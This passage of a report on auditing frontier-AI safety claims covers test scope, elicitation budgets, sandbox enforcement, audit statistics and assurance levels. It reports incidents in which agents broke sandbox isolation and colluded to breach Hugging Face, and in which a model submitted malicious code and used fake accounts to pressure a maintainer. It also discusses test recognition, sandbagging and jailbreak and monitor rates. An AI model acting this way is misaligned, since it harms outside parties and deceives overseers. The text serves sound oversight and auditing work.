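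In the scheming example, the restricted claim might be: "The model schemed in 5% of test runs. Evidence on test recognition suggests a rate of about 25% in ordinary use, so we do not claim that the model meets the 10% limit."

An outside auditor with ordinary API access can do much of this, because the main evidence is the model's behavior. The fourth step treats the signs of a test as another condition to relax, like tool or token limits. Auditors could add "looks like ordinary use" as a column in a table like the one above and check whether it interacts with the other conditions. For example, a model might notice a test only when it has a browser, as could happen in BrowseComp.

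The hardest part is building a realistic version of ordinary use. If the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, it can choose a setting in which the model behaves well, just as it can choose a convenient scope. Vishwarupe and colleagues want independent auditors to be able to contest the choice. For some tasks, no realistic version exists. An elaborate attack on an invented company may be recognisable as a test however the auditor presents it, which leaves the claim undetermined. Many tests of dangerous capabilities could have this problem. A developer can still support a ceiling claim then by showing separately that the model was trying, for example by fine-tuning it to succeed at the task.

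The TRACE paper applied TRACE only to published incidents and did not test any models. In the OpenAI and Apollo case, it found a risk of inversion but could not confirm an inversion, because the published report gave no usable threshold and no results from ordinary use.

### How much elicitation is enough

Ordinary customers don't retrain a model on hacking challenges, give it 50 million tokens for one puzzle or let it submit 999 answers. One could object that a capability level measured this way doesn't reflect how any real user works, and that a company acting on it would burden its customers with unnecessary safeguards. Evidence from everyday work offers some support for this objection. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on real research tasks inside two AI companies with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, all at 80% success. The extrapolated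 figures were 33 times higher than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times higher than Google's. METR also acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

A ceiling claim about misuse has to hold for the most capable attacker it covers, and the typical customer's experience provides little evidence about that attacker. Attackers can also pick the tasks a model does best and do the rest themselves. A maximum score is therefore relevant to a ceiling claim, even if it is a poor predictor of how useful a product will be.

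How much effort to put into elicitation therefore depends on who the attacker is. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder on which some rungs are already in place. A model that adds the same few rungs for everyone may leave a novice far from causing harm and take a well-equipped laboratory all the way. By this reasoning, testers could match their effort to the claim as follows:

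| Attacker in the claim | What the tests should include |
|---|---|
| A novice using the product | The product's tools, known ways round refusals, repeated attempts and a budget that an individual can afford |
| A skilled criminal group | All of that, plus custom scaffolds, other AI models and much larger budgets |
| Anyone who obtains the weights | All of that, plus fine-tuning and the removal of every safeguard |

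Prices help decide what belongs in each row. An average run with AISI's 50 million tokens costs about $10, which a novice can afford, so a claim about novices should not exclude such runs. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a run costs $10 and one in twenty succeeds, a success costs $200. A developer that sets a limit because attackers could not afford more should publish this figure so readers can judge whether the limit is realistic.

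How long the claim has to last also matters. AISI points out that as token prices fall, more people can afford capabilities that were once too expensive. Suppose an attack costs $8,000 in tokens today and the claim covers people who could spend $1,000. If prices halve every year, those people will be able to afford the attack in three years, even if the model hasn't changed. A company that runs the model on its own servers can let the claim expire after six months and test again, but a company that has released the weights cannot take them back. It should therefore test with the budgets and training methods it expects attackers to have for as long as people are likely to use the model.

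## Checking that the conditions hold in use

A test can show how a model behaves under certain conditions, but not whether customers will keep to them. A coding agent (a model that writes and runs code by itself) may be harmless "with network access off", but that finding no longer applies once a user turns it on. A reviewer therefore has to find out what keeps each condition in place.

### Enforced, contractual and assumed conditions

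A condition is enforced if a technical control prevents people or models from breaking it. It is contractual if someone has promised to keep it, and assumed if the developer merely expects it to hold. "Without network access" could be any of these. The developer's servers might block all connections, the customer might have agreed not to connect the model, or the developer might believe that few customers will connect it.

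| Kind | What can break it | Evidence a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | A fault, an attacker, or anyone with permission to change the setting | The settings on the live product, a list of who can change them, the results of attempts to defeat the control, and alarms that would reveal a failure |
| Contractual | Anyone willing to break a promise | The terms, whom they bind, how the developer would notice a breach, and what it did about earlier ones |
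| Assumed | Any change in how people use the product | Measurements of actual use, repeated over time |

A contractual condition can support a claim about careless use much better than a claim about deliberate attacks, because contracts work best on people with something to lose. A hospital will probably respect a clause against connecting a model to patient records, but a criminal with a stolen credit card will ignore it.

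Testing an enforced condition takes many attempts. If testers try 300 times to break out of a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and always fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt, at 95% confidence. A company that runs 20,000 agents in the sandbox could see up to 200 escapes. Even that estimate assumes that the agents are no more skilled than the testers and don't share what they learn.

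Assumed conditions are often the easiest to check. For example, a developer that hosts its own model can count how many sessions have network access turned on and publish that count instead of an assumption.

### The Codex sandbox

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a sandbox with network access off by default. According to the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, the cloud version originally had no network access. Users wanted more freedom, so they can now choose for each project whether the agent can reach no sites, only listed sites or the whole internet. When Codex runs on a user's own computer, the user can also let a command run outside the sandbox if it fails inside.

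"Network access off" was therefore an enforced condition at launch and later became a default. The default still restricts the agent, but the developer can only assume that the user will keep it. How much this matters depends on the threat. OpenAI wanted the default to reduce data leaks and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. The user is a likely victim of both, and so has a reason to be careful with the setting. In a claim about misuse, however, the user is the attacker and will change any setting that gets in the way.

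Switching the network on affects some safety claims and not others:

| Claim | Once the user allows internet access |
|---|---|
| The agent cannot send project files to outside sites | Fails, or shrinks to "only to sites the user allowed" |
| The agent is unlikely to meet hidden malicious instructions | Weaker, because the agent can read more material from strangers |
| The agent cannot edit files outside the project | Survives until the user approves a command outside the sandbox |
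| The model refuses harmful cyber requests, and a monitor checks its conversations | Survives, because neither safeguard depends on the sandbox |
| The model may have High cyber capability | Survives; Irregular ran its tests with the sandbox off and web search on |
| The model scores below the median expert on laboratory protocols | Not assessed, because OpenAI ran this test without browsing |

OpenAI already treats the model as High in biology, so nothing important depends on the last claim. The remaining safeguards matter more, and they are far from perfect. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 78% of violating user prompts and 89% of violating model responses. Only 24% of the responses it flagged were real violations, so human reviewers have many false alarms to sort through. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six complete ones. The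 UK's AISI built another in about ten hours of manual work. With up to 200 attempts per request, that jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests.

OpenAI accepted the remaining risk partly because it also tracks suspicious accounts and can ban them. Someone who needs 200 attempts gives the company many chances to notice. A developer that relies on this argument should publish how quickly it detects and bans such accounts, because the jailbreak results alone do not support the argument.

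### When 2% of use carries most of the harm

Suppose a developer finds that users leave the network off in 98% of sessions. It might conclude that a claim limited to those sessions covers almost everything. These invented figures for one month show why that could be wrong:

| | Network off | Network on |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 980,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of a harmful incident per session | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
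| Expected incidents | 9.8 | 10 |
| Average damage per incident | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected damage | $9,800 | $200,000 |

The claim covers sessions with the network off, which make up 98% of sessions but less than 5% of the expected damage. Halving the risk in those sessions would reduce the total damage by about 2%, while halving it in sessions with the network on would reduce the total by 48%.

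In general, if a fraction q of use falls outside the scope and each such use causes r times as much expected harm as a use inside it, the share of harm outside the scope is

qr / (qr + 1 − q).

With q at 2%, the excluded uses account for 17% of the harm if r is 10, half if r is 49 and 95% if r is 1,000, as in the table. A rough argument that r is well below 49 is therefore enough to show that most of the harm falls inside the scope, and the developer does not need a precise value.

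For deliberate misuse, r is likely to be high because attackers choose the conditions that suit them. If 1,000 of the million sessions come from attackers and all 1,000 need the network, attackers make up 0.1% of all sessions but 5% of those outside the scope.

### How the law treats a seller's stated use

Legislators have dealt with a similar problem, in which sellers describe a safe use of a product but profit from a riskier one. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider's advertising and sales statements count as evidence of that purpose, as do its instructions and technical documents. A company therefore cannot use its manual to limit the intended purpose to use without tools while advertising the tools on its website.

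The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must assess the risks of this misuse as well as those of the intended use. If such a system lets users switch on network access, its provider can reasonably foresee that some will do so.

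Under the US regulation 21 CFR 801.4, a medical device's intended uses depend on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Regulators can infer this intent from the company's statements, the device's design and the circumstances of its distribution. They can also consider whether the company knew that people were using the device for a purpose not on the label. But if the device is already authorised for the market, knowing that doctors use it in some other way does not by itself prove that the company intended that use.

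The difference would matter to a company that claims its model is safe without tools. If the company builds a browser into the product, browsing is an intended use under both approaches, whatever the disclaimer says. If customers connect their own browsers against the instructions, that use would still be covered under the European approach as foreseeable misuse. Under the American approach, a reviewer would need evidence beyond the company's knowledge of the practice to count it as an intended use, such as advertising that hints at browsing.

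A disclaimer can still have some effect in EU law. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the customer takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must normally help by handing over documentation, unless it had clearly ruled out that change.

A reviewer can borrow a question from each set of rules, asking what people will predictably do with the model and what the developer's design and sales pages suggest it is for. Neither set was written for the levels in AI safety frameworks. The EU's duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies to high-risk systems, and the American regulation applies to medical devices.

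### The Hugging Face incident

During the July 2026 security test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but both conditions failed. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

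The exact numbers are uncertain because the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators also examined only about a week of activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. But nobody disputes that the isolation failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the same basic account and acknowledges that the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox beforehand.

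A reviewer who had seen only that validation would have accepted the condition as enforced. But in late May, an internal team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Reviewers should therefore ask for every known failure of a control since its last test, including failures that staff considered minor.

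Losing the isolation also changed what the evaluation measured. OpenAI explains that the agents pooled their work and computing power, and so achieved more than any could have alone. A score recorded as the work of one agent with a fixed budget might have been the work of hundreds. OpenAI had also relied on agents to stop when a task was hopeless. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

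Unlike the products on sale, this test also ran without OpenAI's usual production protections or its monitoring of the models' reasoning. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the software and instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident.

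California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about secure sandboxes and robust monitoring, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order against unfair business practices.

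OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The state's allegations are unproven. Even if OpenAI is right that nobody knew about the particular flaws, California could be right that a company should expect some flaw when it tests models trained to find them. A developer that claims its sandbox is secure should therefore name the most capable model it has tested the sandbox against.

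The accounts also differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. California understands OpenAI's position to be that Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's August account is that its own alarm went off on 19 July and that its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the tests. On either account, OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal the failure in time to protect Hugging Face.

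### What claims about released products leave out

The model mainly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A claim about OpenAI's products could have been accurate without covering that model. Internal models can also be more dangerous than released ones, since they may be newer and run with fewer safeguards, as in this evaluation.

OpenAI had identified part of this problem in February, when it wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex card that internal deployment becomes "a meaningful surface to consider" once a model reaches High cyber capability. But whether its framework required safeguards for internal deployment depended on the disputed autonomy condition. Its monitoring of internal Codex use covered only "standard scaffolds", so it would not cover a researcher using unusual software or an evaluation that did not use Codex.

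A developer should therefore state whether its claim covers training, evaluation and staff use as well as released products, and list the safeguards actually running in each. OpenAI, for example, now tests its isolation continuously with simulated attacks. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A reviewer could ask for the results of these tests and how often staff met the 30-minute limit.

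### The UK institute's July test

AISI had a different kind of failure in the same month. It was running a cybersecurity challenge with internet access deliberately on and the developers' misuse filters off, so the agents could reach outsiders without breaking through a barrier. AISI had assumed the agents would keep to the targets in the test.

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 35%. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts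 to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Anthropic published its own assessment in October. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company described the model's behaviour as severe. AISI had also accepted some responsibility, writing that its design choices had "enabled the behaviour" to some degree.

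AISI also pointed out that its combination of conditions does not reflect how the general public gets these models. But Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to invited users for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its public model, Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. For those users, the missing classifiers are a normal condition of use. A reviewer of a claim about Mythos 5 should compare the test with what invited users receive, including whether they can give the model internet access.

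The model's own reasoning could not replace a barrier. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Anthropic noticed the same tendency in separate incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

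These findings complicate the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test, because here the model treated real people as part of a test and behaved badly towards them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even though the model thought that nothing was real. The simulations cannot show exactly what the model would do to people it fully believed were real, but the original incident happened to real people.

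In its October account, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm from models "regardless of whether they behave as expected". So the condition that agents attack only their assigned targets has to be enforced. AISI has been adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and iTnews reports that AISI searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Such a search provides useful evidence on any condition that a developer had previously assumed.

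### Capability gained after testing

Conditions can also change because outsiders improve what they build around a model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and GovAI, call improvements that do not come from the model itself "non-model gains". They describe three main kinds:

- Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs. One such technique let a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, perform on a par with larger reasoning models.
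- Systems gain comes from tools, specialised training or software that coordinates several agents. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw.
- Asset gain comes from things that the developer does not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware.

A developer making a ceiling claim should handle the three kinds differently. It can run tests with more computing power and with the best tools it knows of, but not with tools that nobody has built yet. It usually cannot run tests with restricted assets, such as a government laboratory's secret data, so it should write "not assessed" for them and avoid implying that its result covers the laboratory.

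Goemans and colleagues, like the Frontier Model Forum, would match elicitation to an attacker's resources instead of trying to find the most a model can do. But good software spreads easily once somebody has worked out how to make it, so a claim about attackers with few resources could become false when a better-funded group publishes its tools.

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that most systems built on leading models do not advance the frontier, and they want to keep testing models before release. They are concerned about the minority of systems that do advance it. A developer could look for these by monitoring how customers use its model and by regularly testing the best publicly available software with it. If either reveals a capability above the claimed level, the developer should withdraw the claim for every product that can run the software.

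## Auditing the claim and reaching a verdict

After checking the framework's text, the test conditions and the controls, an auditor still has to decide whether the claim is true and which level the model should have. The order of the work matters, because an auditor who picks the decision rule after seeing the results can often find one that suits the client. A safe order is:

1. Fix the claim, its scope, the records that would settle it and the decision rule.
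2. Obtain access to the model and the records.
3. Select the conditions to test, including some that the developer did not choose.
4. Run the tests.
5. Give a verdict for each condition.
6. Assign the level.

### Fixing the claim, the records and the rule

Before accepting an assurance engagement, an accountant asks whether there are suitable criteria to judge against and whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, adapts these preconditions to AI. A claim about an agent is auditable once somebody has specified four things:

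- the policy the agent must meet, and its version;
- the actions and the period covered;
- the records that would settle the claim, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one;
- the decision rule.

In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The auditable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, a signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment before each email was sent. The agent keeps its own log, a separate authorisation server logs approvals, and a separate mail gateway logs deliveries. One confirmed violation contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every such email and that each one complied. In any other case the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the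 missing record.

One email in the example has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval in the server's complete log, so it contradicts the claim. Another is undecidable because the firm lost the server's log for that hour, which may have contained the approval. The gateway also recorded four emails, while the agent's signed log has three. A signature can show that nobody altered a log's entries, but not that the agent left one out. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident log kept by an agent's own software exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software exposed all of them.

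When the claim is about a safety level, the auditor would name the framework version, the model version, the reference conditions, the test logs and the pass criterion. It also matters who kept the logs, because if the developer's testers hold the only copy, nobody else can tell whether unfavourable runs are missing. A separate team's record of computing use could show runs that the testers left out.

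Zhao also proves that some records can never support a claim. Suppose two histories would leave identical records, but the claim is true in only one of them. A rule based only on those records must give the same verdict for both. Either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong for one of the histories, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". For example, a developer that tests 4 of 12 reference conditions gets the same logs whether or not the model crosses the threshold in the other 8. Without further evidence about how the conditions are related, those logs cannot support a claim about all 12, however careful the tests were.

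### Access and independence

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set the minimum at API access with generous usage limits. To establish an upper bound on risk, the auditor also needs versions of the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues recommend a test environment where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

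Readers also need to know how far the auditor is from the people who built the model. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, grades this distance:

| Grade | Who produced the evidence |
|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line |
| I2 | An independent function in the organisation, with its own reporting line |
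| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome |

In product certification, the first three grades would all count as first-party assessment. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, R-BED does not accept evidence from I0 alone, and the person who approves deployment must not own the evaluation or the business. The grade describes the source of the evidence and does not make it correct, since an outside auditor can still run a poor test.

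### Conditions the developer did not choose

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and success criteria and to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. They also recommend registering the questions, metrics and criteria before anyone knows the results. An auditor can do both by fixing the reference conditions in advance and adding unplanned tests later if needed. These later tests may refute a claim or cast doubt on it, but should never count as support, because the auditor could have picked them for their favourable results. If one gives a surprising result, the auditor can repeat it on fresh tasks to rule out chance.

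Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about what it examined but misleading about the company. Each suggests conditions to add:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while an internal model or a preview for partners carries more risk.
- The tested settings differ from the live ones, or the company changes the live ones later.
- Each component is safe alone, but the assembled system is not.
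- The public API is secure, but a thief could copy the model's weights from a poorly protected research server.

### Four verdicts and the trials they need

Srivastava gives each important claim one of four statuses, which serve equally well as verdicts on single conditions:

- **Supported (bounded):** adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the stated versions, population, period and conditions.
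- **Refuted:** admissible evidence shows a violation.
- **Unresolved:** the evidence is inadequate in some crucial respect.
- **Not applicable:** a written justification, open to review, explains why the claim or condition does not apply.

Zhao's three verdicts correspond to the first three. The fourth is the easiest to abuse because a developer could use it to remove an awkward condition. The auditor should therefore check the justification personally.

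If a claim sets a maximum failure rate, R-BED requires the developer to fix that limit before the test. A failure is whatever the claim rules out, which is a safeguard giving way for a floor claim and the model completing the dangerous task for a ceiling claim. The claim is supported only if the upper end of the result's confidence interval is within the limit, so a test with no failures can still leave the claim unresolved.

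The number of trials follows from a short calculation. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5% when p equals the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The answer is always close to 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials.

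These numbers are minimums. They assume independent trials that represent real use, so 29 attempts at one puzzle do not count as 29 trials. They also assume a one-sided bound, whereas Srivastava's worked example uses stricter two-sided intervals, which would raise the first figure from 29 to 36. In that example, a customer-service agent must not complete refunds above a limit, and the maximum acceptable failure rate is 10%. The agent has no failures in the first 25 attempts, but the true rate could be as high as 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. After the company adds a control, an independent reviewer finds no failures in 60 attempts. The upper bound falls to 6.0%, so the claim is supported.

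Auditors also have to decide in advance how many failures to allow. Under the one-sided rule, a test that allows one failure needs 46 trials for a 10% limit. An auditor who plans 29 trials with no failures allowed, sees one, and then extends the test to 46 gives the developer two chances to pass. A system whose true failure rate is exactly 10% would then pass about 7% of the time instead of at most 5%.

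The limit should reflect how often people will try. Even after 2,995 trials without a failure, the failure rate could be close to 0.1%. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Srivastava's refund agent is invented, and nobody has yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions. The sample sizes come from standard statistics and do not depend on the rest of the framework.

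### An assurance level can also have a narrow scope

Two audits can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off; company statements | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
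| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some access to model internals; log samples; full safety cases; staff interviews | Problems in systems outside the sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections as well | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

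"Frontier AI Auditing" (January 2026) recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

A developer can earn the lower levels on a narrow scope. An AAL-1 audit covers one system, and the company could submit its safest one. An AAL-2 audit covers company practices more broadly but may still examine only one system in depth. Suppose one auditor spends six months on a chat application and the practices around it, while another spends six weeks on an API with code execution. The first audit may earn AAL-2 and the second AAL-1, yet an API customer would learn more from the second. The EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 had the same weakness.

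This is harder at AAL-3, where every company activity is in scope by default. At lower levels, the scope has to appear beside the grade, as in "AAL-2, chat application only". Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to state its scope and assurance level, and to list any exclusions with the reason for each, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access.

### An invented audit of "below High"

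Suppose a company sells a model with a browser and a code-running environment and announces that the model is "below High for cyberattacks". Under the company's framework, a model is High, the top level, if it can complete more than 10% of a set of simulated attacks in any condition on the framework's reference list. Version 3 of that list has 12 conditions, and the company tested the model in 4 of them.

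The auditor and the company agree on the rule before testing. In each condition, the model makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks, drawn at random from a large private pool. If its true success rate were exactly 10%, it would solve four or fewer tasks only 2.4% of the time, and 16 or more 4.0% of the time. "Below High" is therefore supported if the model solves 0 to 4 tasks, unresolved if it solves 5 to 15, and refuted if it solves 16 or more.

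| Condition | In the company's claim? | Tasks solved | Verdict on "below High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No tools, 2 million tokens | Yes | 0 | Supported |
| 2. No tools, 50 million tokens | Yes | 1 | Supported |
| 3. Browser, 2 million tokens | Yes | 1 | Supported |
| 4. Browser, 50 million tokens | Yes | 3 | Supported |
| 5. Code environment, 2 million tokens | No | 4 | Supported |
| 6. Code environment, 50 million tokens | No | 12 | Unresolved |
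| 7. Browser and code, 2 million tokens | No | 7 | Unresolved |
| 8. Browser and code, 50 million tokens | No | 21 | Refuted |
| 9. As 8, with several agents sharing work | No | 17 of 70; 30 logs lost | Refuted |
| 10. As 8, after fine-tuning on hacking tasks | No | Company refused access | Unresolved |
| 11. As 8, with another company's model helping | No | 24 | Refuted |
| 12. As 8, operating a desktop by sight | No | Not run | Not applicable |

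The auditor assigns the level High, which a single refuted condition would have justified. Chance is a poor explanation for the result on condition 8, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would solve 21 or more tasks less than once in a thousand tests.

Condition 9 is refuted despite the lost logs, because 17 successes would exceed the limit even if every missing run had failed. If the 70 surviving runs had contained only 3 successes, the verdict would have been unresolved, because the missing runs could have contained many more. Condition 12 does not apply, because the auditor confirmed that the model accepts only text. Condition 10 remains unresolved because the verdict describes the evidence, but the auditor treats the refusal as unfavourable when assigning a level.

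If conditions 8, 9 and 11 had also been unresolved, neither the auditor nor the company could have said whether the model was High. R-BED does not permit full deployment while a claim about severe harm is unresolved, so the cautious course would have been to apply the High duties until further tests resolved the claim.

Testing more conditions does not make a false "below High" more likely, because the model must pass in every condition. If its true rate in the worst condition is 10% or more, it has at most a 2.4% chance of passing there. Testing more conditions does make a false refutation more likely. If the true rate were exactly 10% in all ten conditions tested, and the results were independent, at least one condition would produce a refutation by chance about a third of the time. An auditor should therefore repeat a borderline refutation on fresh tasks before assigning a level.

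The company's narrower claim survives, because all four of its conditions passed. It may publish this sentence, with the full table attached:

> Our model is High for cyberattacks under version 3 of the reference list, although it was below High in October 2026 with no tools or only a browser.

The company may not publish the second half alone. If it blocked code environments in the product, it could use the narrower claim for that product's duties. Srivastava would give credit for such a block only after tests measured how well it works.

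### Cost, secrecy and payment

An audit costing $300,000 or more is a serious expense for a small developer. Most of the money pays for experts rather than computing. The 1,000 runs in the invented audit would cost about $10,000 at the UK AI Security Institute's average of $10 a run. An auditor can save money by testing the most dangerous condition first and stopping if the result clearly refutes the claim. In the invented audit, condition 8 alone would have settled the level. This saves nothing if the model really is below High, because supporting the claim requires testing every condition. A company that already expects a High result can accept the High duties and skip the audit of its level.

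Companies also have good reasons to protect model weights, and auditors have good reasons to protect dangerous test questions. Companies planning a merger face a comparable problem. They let a small "clean team" study confidential files and keep its members away from decisions in which the information could create a conflict of interest. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on the company's premises and secure computing environments that protect both sides' material. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such an environment, but only with small systems not in production. The board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Secrecy can therefore justify withholding the tasks in condition 8, but not withholding the fact that the model failed it.

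An auditor who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, imposing waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and limiting how much of a firm's income comes from one client. Other professions often see a risk when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's income, but few companies build frontier models, so AI auditors may find it hard to stay below that level. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. It is doubtful whether an auditor who hopes to be rehired qualifies for R-BED's grade I3, which requires no commercial dependence on the outcome.

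A developer could also submit only the claims it expects to pass. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a public registry of audited claims to make this selection visible.

### Stale lists and training to the test

A reference list goes out of date when new tools appear, and a developer that knows the list can train its model to do badly on it. Secrecy can't solve both problems, because developers need to know which conditions their products must meet. It is simplest to publish the conditions and keep the tasks private. The company in the example would know that the auditor will test a browser with 50 million tokens, but not which 100 attacks the auditor will draw.

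Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant marked data in their tests so that they can later check whether a model was trained on that material. These measures protect the test questions better than they protect the audit method. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that publishing an audit method lets developers train models not to show the signs it looks for. Auditors should therefore vary how they present the tasks and include some conditions that they reveal only afterwards.

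R-BED deals with ageing evidence by giving each result an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. By default, a major change to a critical component invalidates the result, a minor change requires a retest, and a patch requires someone to confirm that the result still holds. A claim that loses its evidence goes back to unresolved. The same rule could apply when maintainers add a condition to the reference list. Srivastava acknowledges that many small patches can add up to a large change without triggering a retest.

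### Claims that behavioural tests cannot verify

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that no amount of testing from the outside, which is the basis of most AI audits, can show that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals a property throughout a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. Zhao's argument about identical records leads to the same conclusion, so an auditor who has only behavioural tests should mark the claim "this model has no hidden objectives" as unresolved.

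The argument affects some ceiling claims more than others. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, and Seth and Sankarapu accept that they are often adequate for narrow capability limits with moderate consequences. But they say such tests cannot verify limits on catastrophic capability. In the invented audit, the objection does not affect the three refutations, because deliberate underperformance cannot produce a successful attack. The five verdicts of "supported" depend on the assumption that the model performed as well as it could. Fine-tuning it on hacking tasks would have helped to check that assumption, so the auditor should report that the company's refusal in condition 10 also weakens the results in conditions 1 to 5.

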